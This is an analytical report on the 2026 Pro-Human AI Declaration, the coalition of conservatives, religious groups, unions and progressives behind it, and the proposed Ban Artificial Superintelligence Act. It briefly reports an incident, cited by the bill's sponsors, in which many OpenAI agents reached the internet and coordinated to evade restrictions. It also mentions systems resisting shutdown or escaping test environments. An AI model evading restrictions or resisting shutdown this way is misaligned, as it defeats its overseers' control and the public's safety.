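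Most of the drafting happened before the New Orleans meeting. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the Institute's announcement of the result, Hardin (2026) said that people wrote the text in person at several workshops before the meeting to ratify it, and that a final round of changes followed. Weingarten helped with the draft although she could not attend. The wording on the organisers' page is almost identical to the published version. The page has 34 entries and the final version has 33, because the page lists "Capability Honesty", a duty on companies to describe their systems truthfully, in two groups. If the page preserves the draft that participants saw, they changed very little of it.

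They also disagreed about very little. Even the least popular principle had the approval of 94 percent of the 90 people present, or all but about five. Allen was surprised at how quickly people agreed. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. The figure deserves some caution, because Tegmark had chosen the guests and the Institute had arranged the drafting. It is good evidence that a union official and a Heritage researcher can endorse the same sentence, but much weaker evidence that they would choose the same law.

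### Reading the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. Its principles fall into five groups:

- **Keeping Humans in Charge** (7 principles) has the prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions as in October. Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and nobody may design a system to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
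- **Avoiding Concentration of Power** (6) rules out AI monopolies and government bailouts for AI corporations, and calls for a broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates.
- **Protecting the Human Experience** (7) forbids companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to a machine. Chatbots must pass safety tests before release, and AI should not displace family, friendship or faith communities.
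- **Human Agency and Liberty** (6) denies legal personhood to AI systems, protects speech and religious practice, and gives people rights over their personal data.
- **Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies** (7) makes developers liable for defects, and provides criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

Seven of the 33 principles address the founders' original concern. Six, in the opening group, cover human control over advanced systems, and one, in the next group, covers locking society into a future it cannot leave. The other 26 are mostly about products, markets, rights and legal responsibility. However, the Institute put the control principles first, and it got the prohibition on superintelligence into a document that teachers and pastors were asked to endorse for other reasons as well.

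Three invented cases help clarify how the demands relate. In the first, a company sells children a companion chatbot that encourages them to feel attached to it. In the second, a laboratory lets an unreleased AI system design its own successor without human direction. In the third, a hospital chain replaces its counsellors with AI.

| Principle | Companion chatbot for children | System that designs its successor | AI in place of counsellors |
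|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence race | Does not apply | Applies if superintelligence is the likely result | Does not apply |
| No autonomous self-improvement | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| No exploiting children's attachment | Applies | Does not apply | Applies only to child patients |
| Safety tests for chatbots | Applies | Does not apply before release | Applies |
| Professional duties of care | Applies if it acts as a therapist | Does not apply | Applies |
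| Broad sharing of prosperity | Does not apply | Applies only indirectly | Applies, with no stated remedy |
| Criminal penalties for executives | Apply if the law prohibits the product | Apply if it causes a catastrophe | Do not apply |

The dangers posed by the chatbot and the self-improving system have almost nothing in common, and a law against one could leave the other unaddressed. The only row in the table that clearly covers both is criminal penalties, where the drafters included "child-targeted systems" and those "causing catastrophic harm" in one sentence. The allies all oppose the AI companies and believe the companies' executives should be held responsible for what they build. That can hold a campaign together, but bills come up one at a time, and a company could offer concessions that satisfy only some of the allies.

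The text unexpectedly applies Tegmark's comparison with medicines to chatbots, which must be tested "like drugs" for effects such as more suicidal thoughts and worse mental illness. For highly autonomous systems, it refers to "independent oversight" and review before development but names no agency. A regulator that began with children's chatbots might later have its powers extended to superintelligence. This may be the easiest political route to a superintelligence regulator, but the text doesn't guarantee it. The text also omits Aguirre's compute caps and chip controls, and doesn't mention China or any treaty, so the best-specified parts of his plan have no stated support from the coalition.

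Each camp could find its own cause in the document. Parents got the bluntest language. The principle on children uses "must not", and executives could face prison. For religious groups, the document describes families and faith communities as "the foundational relationships that give life meaning" and refuses to treat machines as persons. Conservatives could point to free speech and to a principle on monopolies that supports entrepreneurs. Progressives and consumer groups got rules on bailouts, liability and corporate influence over regulators. Safety researchers got their prohibition, along with the signatures of organisations that had never campaigned about superintelligence.

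Unions got less from the Declaration than most other groups did. It has general language on shared prosperity and on democratic decisions about the future of work, but nothing on collective bargaining, and replacing staff with software would not in itself break any of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute evidently noticed. It supported the "spirit" of the principles and attached a separate statement, which the Future of Life Institute published beneath the Declaration. The Tech Institute wanted stronger labour rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research, and it rejected the idea that the adoption of AI is inevitable. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. The Verge reported that it had, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and had to correct the report.

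The official version also used the word "spirit". The Future of Life Institute alone signed its preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people and a fringe that wants to replace humanity. The other signatories agreed only with "the spirit of the following principles". A church or a union could therefore sign without accepting every clause or the Institute's account of the danger. This loose commitment helped the list grow to more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations. The Institute kept the AI industry out of the drafting, but the signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to run AI at Microsoft.

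The published principles do not mention racial or other bias in AI systems, which was central to the complaints of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2023, or the electricity and water that data centres use. Allen recalled that participants in New Orleans agreed quickly that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the only weapons the principles mention are weapons of mass destruction. The drafters also did not choose between federal and state regulation. The Institute has since kept the allies talking at gatherings such as the Pro-Human Assembly.

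## Why conservatives and religious groups joined

Many of the conservatives and religious leaders in the coalition had quarrelled with the technology industry before they became interested in superintelligence. They resented its power, feared what its products did to children, or believed that some of its leaders wanted to replace human beings with something supposedly better. Some have also accepted the founders' fear that AI could kill everyone, but others rarely mention it, and most of the Declaration does not depend on that fear.

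### The populists

Steve Bannon objects mainly to the power of AI companies' owners. He has argued for years that technology billionaires are reducing ordinary Americans to serfs, which he calls "techno-feudalism". This puts him at odds with part of Trump's movement, because some of those billionaires, especially Musk, helped Trump win the 2024 election.

Bannon often makes his case in biblical language. He has compared Musk and other technology billionaires to the four horsemen of the apocalypse, who bring disaster in the Book of Revelation. His technology editor, Joe Allen, said in Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) that he did not think Bannon meant this literally. Allen thought Bannon was much more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, which in the Gospels is the one sin God will not forgive.

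Allen has written a book on transhumanism, *Dark Aeon*. In The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming*, he defined transhumanism as a drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Under that definition, even a brain implant that worked perfectly would be objectionable. Allen seems warier of predictions about the singularity, a supposed moment when machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. He told Salon that Alex Jones, founder of the conspiracy site InfoWars, takes the idea "entirely too seriously", while many ordinary conservatives don't know or care about the technology.

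Tegmark invited Allen to the New Orleans meeting after the smaller one in Manhattan, according to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, a summary of The Verge's report. Aguirre's opening speech in New Orleans would have appealed to a populist. Marianna Richardson, who described the meeting for the G20 Interfaith Forum, an association of religious groups, wrote that he called the pursuit of AGI a race to replace human work and the pursuit of superintelligence a race for power. Participants later compared the biggest technology platforms to "digital manor houses" that leave most people with the bare minimum. Bannon has used nearly the same image, and a progressive could use it too.

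The Declaration has several principles for people who think this way, covering AI monopolies, bailouts, companies' influence over their regulators, and the need for democratic support before AI transforms work and society. Bannon went further and signed the superintelligence statement, and he later spoke at the Institute's Pro-Human Assembly. Most of his complaint would remain even if scientists proved that superintelligence could be controlled, because he does not trust its likely owners.

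### Children and the family

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, became concerned about AI because of its effects at home. Hardin reported that when the Declaration came out, Michael Toscano, who directs the group's technology work, said Silicon Valley and the federal government were "engaged in a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He later appeared on the Institute's podcast to explain why chatbots are a rival to families, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, an issue of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

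Toscano fears that AI will replace human relationships, which is a different concern from extinction. A companion chatbot never tires and needs nothing in return, so a lonely teenager may find it easier to talk to than a parent or a friend. If enough people made that choice, families could weaken badly even if no machine escaped human control. The products that work best might do the most damage, because people would have the least reason to give them up. Safety researchers usually define success as a system that does what its user wants, which would not satisfy Toscano.

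The group's demands are also more specific than the Declaration's. *AI at the Vatican*, another issue of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, describes a survey in which the Institute for Family Studies asked Americans about AI and children. Ninety percent thought families should be able to sue an AI company if its products contributed to "suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis, or addiction" in their child. Respondents also overwhelmingly supported a ban on chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. Parents can recognise these harms, and courts can assess them, without a theory about the goals of future AI systems.

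Parents who have lost children give the argument much of its force. The organisers of the New Orleans meeting list Megan Garcia, president of the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, among the participants. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She sued the company, and in September 2025 she testified to a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told her son it was not human or urged him to get help from a person. The Declaration's principles on chatbots that hide what they are, emotional leverage over children and safety tests before release would all apply to a case like hers.

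The Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, had two researchers in New Orleans. Wes Hodges is acting director of its Center for Technology and the Human Person, and the Future of Life Institute lists Daniel Cochrane as a senior researcher. Their attendance helped the Institute because Republican officials read Heritage's work and often hire its staff. It did not commit Heritage to anything in the text, including the prohibition on superintelligence.

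### Human dignity

For many religious participants, the basic question is what makes a person valuable. Jews and Christians traditionally answer that people have worth because God made them in his own image, however well they perform. If worth depended on intelligence, a machine cleverer than people would presumably be worth more than they are. Participants in New Orleans reached a similar position in less theological terms. According to Richardson, they based personhood on vulnerability, dependence on others, and relationships of love and community, as well as on reason. They thought machines imitating intimacy could damage people's sense of their own worth.

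Leo XIV (2026) gave the Catholic version of this argument in an October speech at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. Quoting his own encyclical, he said that AI systems have no body or experience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship means. In his view, they are therefore tools, and giving them rights would be a mistake. He warned that legal personhood for AI risked "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity" (English translation in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). A company could blame its machine, leaving the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

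The Declaration has a principle against legal personhood for AI, which its signatories can support for different reasons. The principle also bars designing AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which only makes sense if a machine might one day deserve it. The Pope's argument seems to rule that out. Stuart Russell and a Catholic bishop could support the same law while disagreeing about whether such a machine is possible.

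The text also restricts transhumanism less than its religious supporters might expect. The Institute wrote the preamble, which warns of a fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity. Replacement also comes up in the principles on family and superintelligence, but none of the 33 principles forbids brain implants or selecting a child's genes. The principles therefore restrict only part of what Allen defines as transhumanism.

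Evangelicals have come closest to the founders' position. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads an association of Hispanic evangelicals, wrote an open letter to Trump. They wanted America to develop powerful AI tools quickly, but not to build autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control. Their argument was almost exactly Aguirre's case for Tool AI, and it let them praise Trump's ambitions for AI while asking him to restrain part of it. Moore and Walter Kim later endorsed both the superintelligence statement and the Declaration.

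The Latter-day Saints in New Orleans were more cautious. Brett Puterbaugh, the Church's head of AI governance, works on how the Church uses AI in products for the public, so his organisation already finds the technology useful. Zachary Davis and Medlir Mema came from Organized Intelligence, an initiative for Latter-day Saints to discuss the ethical, social and religious implications of AI. Discussing those implications is not the same as demanding a prohibition, and their presence is not evidence that the Church accepts the extinction argument.

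### The Institute's religious outreach

The Future of Life Institute has two staff members who work with religious groups. Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, is its faith liaison in the United States. He tells congregations how AI is likely to affect them and connects them with one another. He also advises *The New Atlantis*, a journal on technology and ethics with many conservative readers, and is the lead author for an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Will Jones leads religious engagement in the Futures programme. In his entry on the organisers' page, he describes religious communities as "influential avenues for change" that can help with "building bipartisan momentum".

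Richardson wrote that participants regarded religious communities as essential partners because people already trust them, though many of these communities felt unprepared to discuss AI. The participants recommended listening first to congregations' worries, especially about young people, jobs and feeling powerless. That was good advice, since pastors are unlikely to preach about losing control of AI if their congregations worry mostly about jobs.

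As part of this outreach, the Future of Life Institute announced more than $1.5 million in the spring of 2026 for 16 religious projects on the challenges of the race to AGI. The average grant was over $90,000, which could pay for a member of staff at a small religious charity. Such grants make it harder to tell how much of the religious concern already existed and how much the Institute helped to produce. But they can't explain the views of the largest religious bodies, such as the Catholic Church, which certainly didn't need the Institute's money to take an interest.

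Pope Leo XIV declared an interest in AI within days of his election in May 2025. That September, Tegmark and Jones went to the Vatican for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, where Tegmark signed an appeal to Leo along with Yoshua Bengio, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the musician will.i.am. The signatories wanted leaders to uphold several limits on AI, including that it should remain "a tool, not an authority", the Future of Life Institute reported. In October, the Pope's adviser Paolo Benanti signed the superintelligence statement.

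Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. He called for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). Jones described the encyclical as "a direct rebuke" of the companies' aim of building superintelligence, and thought Leo had championed many of the Declaration's principles. He had some grounds for this, since the encyclical includes the line "Humanity must never be replaced or surpassed", quoted in the Institute's newsletter. But the Pope presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies Jones had in mind. The Vatican wants to talk to these companies, which the Institute kept out of New Orleans.

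On 28 September 2026, during a flight home from France, a reporter asked Pope Leo XIV whether AI might wipe out humanity. He took the experts' concerns seriously and would not dismiss them as "fake news", but he also said, "Am I in panic mode? No, I'm not. I sleep at night" (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). Winfield, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, reported the answer as contradicting Trump, who had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". The answer did contradict Trump, but it was also much milder than what the Institute's scientists say.

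On 30 October, the Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, held a joint meeting of scientists and church officials. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for* (2026) described it as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to engage with experts. Russell warned that the leading developers admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Tegmark said the Vatican could help steer AI "onto a better pro-human path". Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, said scientists and the Church came from different points of view but both asked how to keep AI at the service of people.

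Leo then received the participants in the Apostolic Palace and made five points:

- People can still choose the future of AI, and they have a duty to reject some of its uses.
- Machines are tools, not persons.
- Humans must keep control of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force.
- Everyone should share in the benefits of AI, especially those most in need.
- The world lacks institutions, above all international ones, that can put agreed principles into practice.

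None of the five was a call to prohibit superintelligence. Leo XIV came closest when he said that a reliable system that serves people was worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody could adequately predict or control. He also criticised people who see AI merely as a race to win. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Institute has supported since 2015.

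The speech helped the Institute, but it doesn't fit easily with the politics of its conservative American allies. The Pope considered the lack of international institutions the most urgent problem, and many of Bannon's followers deeply distrust such institutions. The Pope's example of a decision that can reduce a person to "a mere data point" was an entry in a border control database, a concern that Trump's supporters don't usually share. On the other hand, Aguirre's plan ends in a treaty, which the coalition's Declaration does not mention, so the Pope is closer to Aguirre on this point than the Declaration is.

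### States' rights and national security

Some conservatives care as much about who regulates AI as about what the rules are. State legislatures have written most of the existing AI safety rules, and the industry wants a federal law to override them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House, turned against one such proposal in June 2025 because she thought it violated states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped defeat it the next month because she did not want Congress to block the states before it had passed its own protections for children and privacy.

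These Republicans' argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone could think superintelligence is impossible and still want Tennessee to protect its musicians from fake recordings of their voices. The argument makes these Republicans useful to the coalition whenever somebody proposes preemption, but it gives them no reason to support a federal prohibition. They might even oppose a powerful new federal agency like the one Tegmark wants. The Declaration doesn't address how power should be divided between Washington and the states.

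National security gets only slightly more attention. The preamble mentions it, and one principle would keep AI systems from controlling weapons of mass destruction. Julia Senkfor of the American Security Foundation, who was in New Orleans, had a different concern and had written a report on antisemitism in language models and on foreign groups that use AI systems to manipulate opinion. Conservatives who worry about national security often draw the opposite conclusion from the Institute's. If China is a dangerous rival, as Trump regularly says, the obvious response is to build advanced AI before China does. Aguirre answers that winning the race would bring no advantage, because nobody can use a machine that is out of control. His reply is reasonable, but it only persuades people who already accept the founders' view that control is unlikely.

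### Republicans in office

The Institute's best-documented official link is with Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. In March 2026 he directed state agencies to work with the Institute on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form on which residents can report harm from AI, according to a summary that accompanied Hardin's announcement. The project targeted dangerous AI companions. DeSantis had also proposed a Florida AI Bill of Rights, under which children would need a parent's permission to have an account with a chatbot companion. He has defended the right of states to pass such laws, arguing that a president cannot override them with an executive order.

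DeSantis's requests are about families and his state's authority, not extinction. The partnership still gave the Institute a valuable working relationship with a prominent Republican governor on a problem that voters understand. Florida later opened a criminal investigation of an AI company, which the Institute says was the first of its kind. The investigation fits the Declaration's demand for criminal penalties, but it is not evidence of the Institute's influence, because a prosecutor can start one without a charity's help.

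Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has combined more of the coalition's arguments than any other Republican in Congress. He made the populist case at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, where he attacked transhumanism as hostile to the American tradition of respect for ordinary working people. With the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, he has introduced bills to protect children by banning AI companions for minors, and to address at least part of the founders' fear by having the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems for risks that include loss of control.

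Hawley had heard that fear from scientists close to the Institute. In July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee on which he was the senior Republican. Garcia testified in 2025 to a subcommittee he chaired, four months before she went to New Orleans. These links through witnesses don't show that the Institute wrote his bills or recruited him. The organisers' list for New Orleans includes no sitting member of Congress, and Hawley was not among the prominent signatories the Institute named when it released its two statements. He had also criticised large technology companies since he was Missouri's attorney general, long before the Institute had any significant conservative allies.

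### Conservatives who keep their distance

An early attempt to turn the New Orleans alliance into a popular movement did not last as a joint project. Allen helped found a group called Humans First, and in March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met under its name in a church hall. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had also been in New Orleans and had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years.

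There were earlier signs of this. At the March meeting the organisers stressed that Humans First was nonpartisan, but Spitfire News observed that its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters. The change probably made sense as a way to recruit conservatives, who may trust Kremer more than an organisation that includes climate activists. It also makes sense as a way to influence a Republican president. But it weakens the Institute's theory that left and right are stronger together, because the conservatives continued to support the cause after dropping their partners. The Examiner's headline refers to another likely reason for distrust, since many on the right regard effective altruists, who have funded much AI safety work, as wealthy progressives.

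Other conservatives object to the policies themselves. Kremer led a group to the office of Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, to demand a vote on DeSantis's bill, which the Florida Senate had passed but Perez would not bring to the floor. Spitfire News reported that some of the bill's opponents are against age verification software and digital identity documents. Their objection is serious because a company can't keep children off a chatbot without finding out who is a child, and that usually means checking the age of adults too. Many conservatives who want to protect children from technology companies also don't want to show their identity papers to those companies or the government. The Declaration promises both child protection and control over personal data, but does not say which takes priority when they conflict.

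## Why progressives, unions and consumer groups joined

The progressives, trade unions and consumer groups in the coalition mostly care about who will own AI and who will pay for its mistakes. Many of them had fought large companies over wages, prices, privacy and political spending for years before the Institute approached them, and some still rarely mention extinction. They could work with the Institute because it wanted to restrain the same companies and was prepared to support some of their demands.

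### Wealth and political power

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has been the left's most prominent critic of AI companies in Congress. His Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* carried a one-line summary that AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race", which lists extinction last and only as a possibility. He also cited a poll in which 5 percent of Americans thought the people leading AI's development represented their interests.

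Sanders's economic argument is that most people live on wages, so if AI systems do more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the systems. The owners, whom both Sanders and Steve Bannon call "oligarchs", can spend some of that income on elections and lobbying to get rules that make them even richer. Sanders therefore treats lost jobs and damaged democracy as one problem.

One of Sanders's remedies is public ownership. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies through a fund financed by a one-time tax on their stock. His office announced the bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The idea is in tension with a campaign to stop those companies from building their most ambitious product, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it restrained the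 company and might hesitate to do so.

Other progressives in New Orleans had similar concerns about corporate power. Teri Olle's organization, the Economic Security Project, campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. In her entry on the Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting, she blames corporate concentration for "broken markets, higher prices and fewer choices" and asks who decides the future of AI, who benefits and who bears the risks. Alan Minsky attended for the Progressive Democrats of America, which later signed the Declaration.

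These groups also fear regulatory capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders challenged AI executives at the Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who favour "serious guardrails". A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Such spending can influence other politicians even if it defeats nobody, because they see that they could be targeted too.

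### Jobs and bargaining power

Sanders told the Assembly that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs" and wipe out entire professions (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He had earlier appeared with the leaders of several large unions to ask how anyone could put millions of people out of work without planning for it. He also accepted that AI and robotics had some good uses (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*).

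Forecasts of job losses on that scale are very uncertain, but the unions' argument does not depend on them. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the business cannot run without its workers. If software could do even part of their work, the employer could hold out longer and offer less, so wages might fall before anyone lost a job.

The clearest example comes from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. A studio that owns a convincing digital copy of an actor can use it in scenes for which it would once have hired the actor. The union's members struck for nearly four months in 2023, partly over such copies, and won rules on consent and payment. A few months later, SAG-AFTRA joined the Institute's campaign against deepfakes, and it went on to sign the Declaration. It had therefore allied with the Institute well before New Orleans, over a danger that already existed.

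Other unions object to how employers use AI on people who keep their jobs. At a convention in June 2026, union leaders attacked "bossware" (software that monitors workers), discriminatory algorithms and the harvesting of personal data, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). They also attacked surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about each customer to set their price.

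In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT wanted Congress and the administration to ensure that a human being was in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Her demand is broad enough that a teacher might take it to be about classrooms and Anthony Aguirre might take it to be about superintelligence. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, makes a narrower demand in the same article. He wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi, which would save jobs whether or not the cars needed one.

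Unions are divided over data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt their construction, which Sanders' office presented in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause to protect humanity. Building unions see data centres as a source of well-paid work and believe a moratorium would hurt their members. The Declaration doesn't mention data centres, so unions on both sides of the dispute could support it.

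### Consumers and children

Ralph Nader became known for *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book in which he blamed carmakers for deaths that the industry blamed on drivers. Congress passed a law on federal safety standards for cars the next year. Two organisations he founded, the Center for Study of Responsive Law and Public Citizen, signed the Declaration that the Future of Life Institute displays on its website.

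Consumer groups now make much the same argument about chatbots. A company whose chatbot harms a teenager can blame the user for misusing it or the parents for failing to supervise. Nader answered, in the case of cars, that the manufacturer chose the design and could have chosen a safer one. The Declaration's principles on liability and testing before release apply this reasoning to AI. The history of car safety also weakens Dean Ball's case for letting standards grow out of experience and lawsuits. By the time Congress acted, cars had been in use in America for more than half a century and nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads.

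Two other organisations in New Orleans worked on harm from existing technology. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center studies how AI systems "as they currently exist" affect people's lives. Design It For Us, a coalition of young people who want safer online products, says it has helped pass five state laws, experience the Institute lacked when it started looking for allies.

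Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". That overstates their agreement. They are fighting the same companies, but Sanders wants the public to own half of them, and the Declaration does not commit the others to that.

### Working with people who fear extinction

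Many on the left had good reason to be wary of the Institute. Timnit Gebru and other critics of the 2023 pause letter had already accused the Institute of distracting people from present harm. Some still suspect that the distraction is deliberate. Spitfire News repeated critics' charge that warnings of extinction are a "smokescreen" that lets the largest companies write their own rules. The safety groups accused of this have disputed it.

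Colin McGlynn, who advises the progressive group Demand Progress on AI policy, went to New Orleans with the opposite view. According to his entry on the organisers' page, Demand Progress believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons, and that the tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" are "counterproductive for both sides". In this debate, "AI ethics" usually means work on harm from existing systems, such as biased hiring software, and "AI safety" means work on keeping control of more capable ones.

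The two camps need many of the same legal powers. If an employer's software rejects a job applicant because of her race, or an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment, somebody outside the company must be able to see its records, find out what went wrong and impose a penalty. A law that made developers report serious incidents and admit independent auditors would help both camps.

Other rules would help only one camp. A test for racial bias would do nothing about loss of control, and a limit on computing power would leave biased software in use. McGlynn is probably right that the demands are compatible, and a legislature could pass both rules. But campaigners get limited time with legislators, and a negotiator who is short of votes may give up one rule to save the other, so the question of which should come first remains.

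The camps now overlap more than they did in 2023. The Economic Security Project and Ekō, an international group that campaigns against corporate abuses, both signed the Declaration. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists them as supporters of a separate progressive statement on AI, alongside Demand Progress's education fund and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.

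There is still friction between AI-safety advocates and progressives, some of it from the safety side. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI threatens humanity's existence, attended a joint protest with a left-leaning group in Britain. He disliked the "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood and did not want to support it. AI-risk groups and Sanders's allies have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries, as in North Carolina, where Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee.

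Sanders combined the two concerns. When he announced his ban on superintelligence, he said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". On this view, extinction is the largest of the harms that companies impose on people who never agreed to them. A progressive who already sees pollution or unsafe cars this way needs only some evidence that the danger from AI is real to see AI the same way.

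The Institute employs Wes McEnany to win over unions, and its links with the AFL-CIO have grown. Sunny Glottmann, a policy manager at the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, came to New Orleans in January 2026. In March the Tech Institute signed the Declaration, although the federation itself did not. The Future of Life Institute then signed a letter that the unions cared about, and in September Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly.

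### The Economic Policy Institute letter

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, organised the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, We Build Progress and Workshop. Forty organisations sent it to Congress, including the AFL-CIO, the AFT and unions for service, communications and shop workers (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed later, and the Economic Policy Institute updated its page on 7 May 2026 to include them.

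The signatories were worried about discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the economic stability of working families. They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour market data. They wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", protecting workers everywhere while leaving states free to do more. They argued that a fixed federal standard would soon be out of date, and that states could respond to new risks while Congress was still debating them.

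The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, so signing it did nothing to advance the Institute's central demand. The Institute also signed late, so it probably had no influence on the text. Its signature seems more like a favour to allies. The Declaration had offered workers very little, but by signing the letter the Institute supported their demands in the unions' own language.

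That language may have been awkward for the Institute's conservative allies. The signatories accused the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" and addressed one of their requests to a House Democratic commission on AI. But they also complained that Trump's December 2025 executive order, which was meant to block state AI laws, "blatantly infringes on states' rights". Marjorie Taylor Greene had made the same complaint about an earlier proposal.

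### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

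Their reasons appear in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors cited an incident in which over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if a system became too dangerous for its safeguards, and the sponsors wanted to turn these promises into law.

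The bill has four main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **A temporary pause.** Work on "advanced" AI would stop until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for safety and for reviewing models.
- **A cabinet-level department.** The Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor the most advanced systems, receive companies' plans before development began and decide whether to approve each system for public use. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
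- **Penalties.** A person who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

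The weakest part of the bill is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out actions that would disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and other news reports described the threshold as AI that "exceeds" human ability, but the summary's definition is much broader because it includes AI that only matches it.

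A system could be as good as a skilled professional in many fields without being better than the best people in any. Casar pointed reporters to a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" (last row of the table).

| Test | What it requires | Would it cover this system? |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
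| The bill's first test | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Yes, on a plain reading |
| The bill's second test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Only if it has that ability |
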